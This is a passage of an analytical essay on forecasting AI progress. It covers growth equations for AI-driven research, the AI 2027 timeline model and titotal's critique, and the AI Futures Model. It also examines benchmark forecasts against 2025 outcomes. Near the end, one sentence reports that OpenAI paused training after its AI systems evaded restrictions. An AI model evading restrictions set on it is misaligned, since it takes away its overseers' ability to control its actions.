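Here A is the quality of the software, E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to extra effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the right-hand side becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). When λ equals β, A grows exponentially. When λ is smaller, growth slows. When λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite on a finite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding by that date.

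### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Allowing for better algorithms, she got a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model set the compute requirement the same way and added the effect of AI systems on research.

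The inputs then grew faster than expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The newer data corrected the growth rates but did not test the compute requirement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that the step from brain-sized compute to AGI is an assumption. An error in the requirement does shift the forecast date less when growth is faster. If effective compute grows threefold a year, a tenfold error moves the date by about two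 years, but at twelvefold growth the shift is less than one year.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. A supplement by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers about 30 times as fast and in many copies. The simpler version of the forecast based the requirement for a superhuman coder on METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

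The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to an accelerating one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the time horizon after t months gives

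time horizon = starting value × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The starting value multiplies the result but does not affect the date when it becomes infinite. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, before accounting for AI systems speeding up research.

| Starting time horizon | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
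| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the published code with the last starting value. The code also included the exponential curve and random parameter values. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The model gives nearly the same date for an AI system that can do 15 minutes of work and for one that can do almost nothing, so that date comes from the shape of the model's curve.

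### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal critiqued the model and its code in mid-2025. One complaint was that the forecasters drew most parameters from probability distributions but fixed the 10% at a single value. With 5%, the curve starting from 15 minutes reaches ten years of work after 51 months instead of 37, and with 15% it does so after 28. The simulations therefore left out one of the largest sources of the model's parameter uncertainty.

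titotal also objected to the choice of curve. "Faster than exponential" describes infinitely many curves, and the forecasters had given little reason to prefer theirs. They had argued, for example, that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for AI systems, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three free parameters. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve had become infinite and the other had reached only a few months.

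The forecasters had not compared their simulated curves with past data, so titotal ran the model backwards from 2025. The median accelerating curve did not match METR's earlier measurements at all. The "exponential" curve came closer, but it was not really exponential because the model also sped up research as AI systems improved. This speedup implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. As in other comparisons with data the modellers already had, a mismatch is stronger evidence against the model than a match would have been in its favour.

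The forecasters preferred a more elaborate version, which began with the date when AI systems would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The supplement presented a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal found that the code didn't use this curve. Instead, Lifland and Jurkovic had each entered their own interval, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The supplement did list these intervals in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought they came from the fitted curve.

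### "Least bad" as a defence

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. Lifland also granted that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible.

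They did not change their position on the main dispute. Lifland argued that a forecast has to include important influences even when nobody has data on them, and that forecasters should adjust their estimates by judgement. On RE-Bench, for instance, a curve fitted without a judgement about its ceiling levelled off at a score of about 0.5, although reference solutions already scored 1.0. He called the model the "least bad" available and thought it worth publishing because other people could see the reasoning, criticise it and build on it. In an updated version, the two forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, but the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 was still 25–40%.

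Lifland is right that leaving out an influence is also an assumption. A model without AI-assisted research sets its effect to exactly zero, which few people believe. But that argument supports giving an unknown number a wide distribution. The original model did not do this for the 10%, though the updated version did. A model can also be the least bad one and still give unreliable probabilities. His transparency argument is the strongest of the three, since titotal could find the faults only because the forecasters had published their code.

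### What changed in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The new one still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but as a function of effective compute instead of time, so the horizon grows more slowly if growth in investment or staffing slows. In the model's three stages, AI systems take over coding, then match the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improve themselves without human help.

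With Lifland's median parameters and the accelerating curve, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI systems before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
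| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a separate input to research | about 1 year |

Much of the two-year item comes from diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI systems permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption. In the growth equation above, with λ equal to β and human effort rising steadily, a one-time doubling of effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. As ideas get harder to find, growth falls back to its old rate, and software ends up twice as good as it would have been. The group also found a bug in how the old model estimated the speed-up from AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder.

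Only the first item in the table consists mainly of new parameter values. The group says its improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The revision gives a rough idea of the structural uncertainty, because largely the same people, using much the same data, moved their date by up to five years when they changed the equations. In January 2026 they corrected an error in their comparison of the two models, which pushed the new model's date back slightly further.

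The choice of growth curve still matters in the new model. With Kokotajlo's parameters, coding is fully automated in about 2029 if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and in 2034 if it grows exponentially. The exponential date moves to 2030 if the time horizon doubles every four months, in line with the most recent data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's output by judgement. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding, but his own median is mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. These adjustments informally allow for model discrepancy. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the old model, moving its median from December 2028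 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks better, though he bases this on the new model rather than on an outcome.

### Can research labour replace compute?

After AI systems take over research, the new model's forecast depends on whether progress can keep speeding up without more compute. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 70% as long as the last. In the new model's median case, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of its simulations.

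Much depends on how badly researchers need compute for experiments. AI systems could supply a hundred times as much research labour, but they would need computer chips to test their ideas. Economists describe such a trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another. If labour and compute begin with equal importance, research output relative to its starting level is

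output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute and L is labour, each relative to its starting level. The table shows what happens if labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | 1 time (no change) |

When σ is above 1, more labour can raise output without limit. When it is below 1, the amount of compute limits how far labour can raise output, and at σ = 0.5 even unlimited labour could at most double output.

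In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They inferred it from how the companies responded to prices. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the two inputs are easy to substitute. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per researcher.

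Their other version measures compute by how many experiments it can run at the scale of the leading AI systems. Those systems have grown so much that a full-scale experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution in this version is −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this equation, so the estimate is best read as close to zero, which would mean that labour can hardly replace compute.

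With an elasticity of 2.58, AI systems could accelerate their own development despite a shortage of compute, provided the returns to research were strong enough (λ greater than β). With an elasticity near zero, progress could accelerate only as fast as companies added compute, whatever the values of λ and β. Nearly the same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment. The baseline estimate of 2.58 is closer to the truth if researchers can learn most of what they need from small trials, while the estimate near zero is closer if results from small trials often fail to carry over to large systems.

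More years of the same data may not settle this. The data cover four fast-growing companies, which may have bought compute because investors gave them money rather than because compute's relative price fell. The labour in the data is also almost entirely human, whereas the forecast concerns a sudden, large increase in automated labour with a nearly fixed supply of chips. A company could learn more from an experiment that gives similar research teams very different amounts of compute and compares what they achieve.

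### Chance that remains when every parameter is known

Even if we knew λ, β and σ exactly, we could not calculate an exact date if progress depends on discoveries that come at random times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns the growth equation for fully automated research into a random process. Improvements arrive one at a time, each raises software quality by a fixed percentage, and better software makes the next one arrive sooner on average. The explosion time is when the equation's solution reaches infinity.

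Li and colleagues took λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months from a working paper that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026. With these values, each doubling takes on average about 24% less time than the one before. The curve has the same form as the one in AI 2027, but its doubling times shrink faster and it describes software quality instead of task length. Li and colleagues stress that the results illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast real events.

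| Size of each improvement | Mean explosion time | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

If progress consists of many small steps, early and late arrivals average out and the date is almost certain. Luck matters a great deal when there are only a few large steps, because the first few waits make up most of the total time.

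Waiting does not reduce this uncertainty in relative terms. If each improvement is a doubling and the expected wait for the next one is 4.5 months, the 90% range for the remaining time is 9.7 to 31.9 months. When the expected wait has fallen to one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. The upper end is still 3.3 times the lower end because each doubling shortens all future waits by the same proportion. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while the expected wait for the next doubling was still at least 5.6 months.

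An observer would also be slow to recognise the acceleration. Li and colleagues imagine a monitor who sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating by a known amount. If each improvement is a doubling, the monitor needs to see nine to keep the chance of either error below 5%. That takes about 17 months on average, leaving between 0.9 and 2.8 months. If each improvement is 1%, the monitor needs to see 130, but can decide after about seven months, leaving about ten. Real observers have a harder task because they see published papers and product releases, not the improvements.

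Uncertainty about the parameters has a larger effect on long delays. The working paper cites a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for λ/β, the ratio that must exceed 1 for an explosion. A distribution that matches this interval gives a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years. The wait is extremely long when the ratio is barely above 1, and these cases make the average infinite.

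If the equation includes a fixed delay, however short, before each improvement reaches the AI systems doing the research, software quality never becomes infinite in this model. Growth is still very fast with a three-month delay, as the logarithm of software quality doubles about every six months. The delay may make little difference to a forecast of when AI systems will pass a given level, but a model that uses the date of infinity as its forecast can produce that date only if it leaves the delay out.

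### How many independent models are there?

The dates from these models are fairly close together. The updated version of Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, the AI Futures Model gives about 2030, and GATE, a model of automation and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median parameters. Treating the models as an ensemble may not justify more confidence in these dates, despite the agreement.

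Sarma and colleagues describe the field as having few independent models and modellers. For this claim they cite only Cotra's report and a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, both older than most of the models in question. They disclose that AI systems did the main drafting of their review and that human researchers directed, checked and revised the text, so its claims need checking against other evidence. The review's summary also describes surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as "independent" approaches whose shared shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. The review also says that independent researchers have not systematically looked for coding errors in influential models. That may be true of the field as a whole, but titotal did go through the AI 2027 code.

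The models' own histories support the claim of dependence better than those citations do.

| Model | Source of the main assumption | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute needed to train a brain | Set the method for the next two |
| Full Takeoff Model | Same as biological anchors | Davidson also co-wrote the working paper that Li and colleagues use |
| GATE | Same as biological anchors | Also models the automation of AI research |
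| AI 2027 timeline model | METR's time horizons | Lifland worked on this and the next |
| AI Futures Model | METR's time horizons | Replaced the AI 2027 model |
| Li and colleagues | Growth equation from the working paper | The working paper draws on estimates of λ/β that Whitfill co-wrote |

The six models therefore rest on roughly three sources: a comparison with the brain, one set of task measurements, and one growth equation. These sources also overlap. The Full Takeoff Model contains a version of the growth equation, and every model that gives calendar dates depends on forecasts of the same companies' spending on compute. If that spending stalls, all of those dates will be too early.

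Nobody can measure this dependence as Pennell and Reichler did for the CMIP climate models. They compared each model's output with observations, but none of the events that the AI models forecast has happened. If, for illustration, the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the six models would provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. A correlation near zero seems unlikely because the models share sources.

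The models also forecast different things. The AI Futures Model's date of about 2030 is for the automation of coding, while GATE's 2034 is for AGI, so an average of the two would not be a forecast of either event. Surveys and prediction markets also provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because the people who answer them can read the models. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

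The AI Futures Project also considers a forecast based on less direct evidence, the revenue of the leading AI companies. That revenue is about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. If the trend continued, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain or on time horizons, so an error in METR's tasks would not affect it. But it assumes that a young industry can maintain its growth rate while expanding 5,000-fold, and every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off.

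Combining the dates from these models therefore adds little to the best model's forecast. The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions change the date. Switching from an accelerating to an exponential time horizon makes the date five years later with Kokotajlo's parameters. The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two elasticities determines whether research can accelerate without more compute, and adding a delay removes the explosion. Forecasters could build a better ensemble by varying these choices deliberately, as Jebeile and Crucifix recommend for climate models, and using every version to forecast the date of the same event.

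At least one member of the ensemble should also base its requirement on something other than METR's tasks. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate measurements of how much AI systems speed up programmers, because that is closer to what the models are meant to forecast. He would need a careful study roughly every six months for several years, and no such series existed when he wrote.

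## How forecasts of AI progress have fared against outcomes

Nobody can yet score the dates that causal models of AI progress give. But forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions, mostly about benchmarks (sets of test problems used to score AI systems), and the target dates for many of these have passed.

### Backtests on benchmark scores

In 2024 David Owen tried to predict AI systems' scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from the compute used to train each system. He succeeded for the overall score but not for individual tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for forecasting the scores of the leading AI systems.

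Each method starts from an AI system's release date or its training compute. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve from that input straight to the benchmark score. The other four first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then convert ability into a score. Starting from the release date, the two steps are:

ability = a + b × release date

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × ability))

One measure of ability, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between AI systems. The other is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two answers they prefer.

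Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods with a form of rolling-origin evaluation. They sorted 38 AI systems by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They counted errors only for leading systems. The table gives the root-mean-square error over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

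| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The actual forecasts, made in February 2025, used release date and Elo because nearly every leading system has an Elo rating. The backtest gives limited support for using them this way, because it includes few leading systems and some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts extended eleven months ahead.

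The forecasts for January 2026 were a best score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and 66% on Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%. The first forecast was about 6 points too high and the second 16 points too low, so the average error was 11 points, slightly more than the backtest suggested.

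Pimpale and colleagues did worse on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. They forecast 0.73 and the outcome was 1.13. Their forecast was bound to be low, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the AI systems that supplied the data. Such effort can affect scores as much as the choice of AI system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues wrote for it, and 62% with the best public software. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome was inside the interval, but this is a weak test of the forecast because the interval spans almost eight years.

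### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because early AI systems all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the AI system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

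Among leading systems, C has risen by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In a hindcast from September 2024, a straight-line projection slightly underestimated C over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard test because the first AI systems with reasoning training appeared just afterwards.

Their forecast can also be checked against later data. They found that a time horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58). GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a C of 2.65. Adding half a year's progress gives a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours. METR changed its task set in January, which may explain part of the gap.

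Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could detect an acceleration. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. If an acceleration has a prior probability of 20% and the method never misses one, the probability of an acceleration after an alarm is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%.

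New results can also change the ratings of older AI systems. In February 2026, one forecaster used an extended version of Epoch's index to estimate time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published any. The conversion to time horizons relied on eight earlier systems. The estimates put Opus 4.6 far ahead, mainly because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the index rated as very difficult. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on the puzzles. Adding its scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead. A strict hindcast of such an index therefore has to recalculate every rating using only the scores available at the time.

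### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people answered a survey about the year ahead between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes Epoch AI reports. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

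| Quantity | Value near the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
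| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The two-step curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted is a harder baseline, and the median did no better than the curve on two benchmarks. The median missed by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Cybench, and the curve missed by 6 and 16, though the curve came out a few weeks after the survey closed. On RE-Bench, the median was far more accurate than the curve.

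About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%, but on the revenue question only 58% did. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, from August 2024. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have said $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

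The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its AI systems were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three decisions by one company are far too few to conclude that the forecasters lacked skill.

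### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

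The forecast missed by less than the percentages suggest. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the results, the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. The four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. If an AI system had a 14% chance on each problem, independently, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The question also asked for the best score of any system, and a high score by chance is more likely when several systems are counted. The result is still evidence against the median forecast, but weaker evidence than reaching the 2030 figure years early would suggest.

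In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon measured by METR to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR's chart already showed 3.1 hours in May. Even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, the best would reach about seven hours by the end of the year.

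The forecast could still turn out right merely because METR's measurements are incomplete. METR warns that its chart does not cover all of the most capable AI systems, and it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those it has not measured. If it publishes no higher estimate before the deadline, the official answer will stay near three hours, whatever the best systems can do.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster judged by early March that their mid-January prediction of the year's 50% time horizon was clearly too low.

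### AI 2027 at about two-thirds speed

The scenario AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues compared the actual pace of change in each quantity with the pace the scenario had predicted. They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace, so the group averaged within categories first to keep compute from dominating. Without that step, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The step is sensible because the dispute over timelines is mainly about what AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its pace, the events it placed in 2027, from the automation of coding to AI far beyond human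 ability, would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, they would end about a year earlier.

The grades for individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

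METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had published, which contained an error. The first figure is better for judging the model, and the second for judging what readers were told.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI systems speed up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. After a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, the group lowered its estimate of the speedup for early 2025, which meant that the scenario's starting point had been too high. One of the forecasters explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflects this correction rather than slower growth since then.

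In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and estimated that events had moved at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both assessments are weakened by the forecasters grading themselves, although they published the predictions and grades for others to check.

It is also debatable whether AI 2027 was a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He says he and his coauthors tried to make it as plausible as such a detailed story could be, knowing that any particular detail might be unlikely. A scenario gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration.

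The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record with a similar limitation. It made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Without a baseline, it is unclear whether a 48% success rate is good, because that depends on how bold the predictions were.

The expert panel underestimated progress and AI 2027 overestimated it, but part of the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks. The forecasts from AI 2027, the survey and the fitted curve were all too high on SWE-bench Verified, while those from the survey and the curve were too low on Cybench.

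### One release, many answers

OpenAI announced its reasoning system o3 while the 2025 survey was open. The announcement raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Anyone who failed to foresee reasoning training would have been too low on several benchmarks at once.

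Ho and colleagues support the same point with more data. Their equation uses a single number for each AI system to predict most of the variation in scores on benchmarks with many results. The five benchmarks in the survey are therefore far from five independent tests. The 906 intervals also add little independent evidence, since they concern only seven outcomes in one year.

### Faulty and worn-out benchmarks

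A benchmark score depends on flaws in the benchmark as well as on the ability of AI systems, so a forecast of the score has to account for both. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that AI systems often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. They make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an AI system that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, which is below the forecasts of 87% and 88%.

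Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held scores down. It cites error rates of only 5–10% and reports that 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one AI system. Some of those successes may come from leakage, because OpenAI's audit also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training. The published score does not show how much faulty tests lowered it or leakage raised it.

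In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, published a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The survey's median forecast had been within one point of the outcome on the uncorrected version. The starting figure given to respondents came from OpenAI's own evaluation of o3, whereas the outcome came from Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3 had scored only about 19%.

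OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, during the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and further progress no longer shows. A method for forecasting five years ahead therefore usually can't be tested on a single benchmark, because the benchmark saturates first. Scales that combine several benchmarks, such as Epoch's, reduce this problem but still have the faults of the benchmarks they combine.

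### From benchmark scores to dates for AGI

Even an excellent record of forecasting benchmarks would be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this years or decades later. Over one year, the group with later dates forecast benchmarks slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

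Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI system could beat experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to replace them. Testing Lifland's view against Erdil's would require outcomes on which they disagree, such as how much research AI systems complete without help.

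Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. We could not determine from any benchmark result which of these dates is more accurate.

Revising a forecast does not test it either. The AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later during 2025. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier in August 2026, and in November it published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. These revisions record how the forecasters interpreted new evidence, but only whether the event happens will show if they interpreted it well.

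### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Some forecasts apply only under a stated condition. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. An evaluator can score such a forecast only if its condition comes true.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which soon became doubtful. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, and in September it paused the training of its latest AI systems, as the Associated Press reported. If the automation of coding now arrives later than forecast, that will be weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecasters can reply that companies did not go at full speed. If it arrives on time or early despite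 the pauses, the forecast was too cautious about what full speed could achieve.

Evaluators could correct forecasts for a pause, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected climate projections for emissions. A short pause needs little correction, since losing two weeks lowers time horizons by about 8% if they double every four months. A long pause, or one that affects only some companies, would require a model of what companies would otherwise have done. Evaluators should choose that model before seeing the outcome.

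Forecasts can also change the decisions that determine the outcome, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that helps bring the progress about, or it may persuade governments to slow it. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, is openly trying to influence policy. It says that in August 2026 it published proposals for pacing American AI development, and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

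If governments adopt such proposals and progress slows, the original dates will look wrong even if they would have been right without the warning. Nobody can rerun those years without the forecast to check. But forecasters shouldn't get credit for every slowdown. OpenAI's September pause followed incidents in which its AI systems evaded restrictions, and it might have happened even if nobody had published a timeline. Forecasters can make their predictions easier to judge by publishing two versions, one for the policies they expect and one for the policies they recommend.
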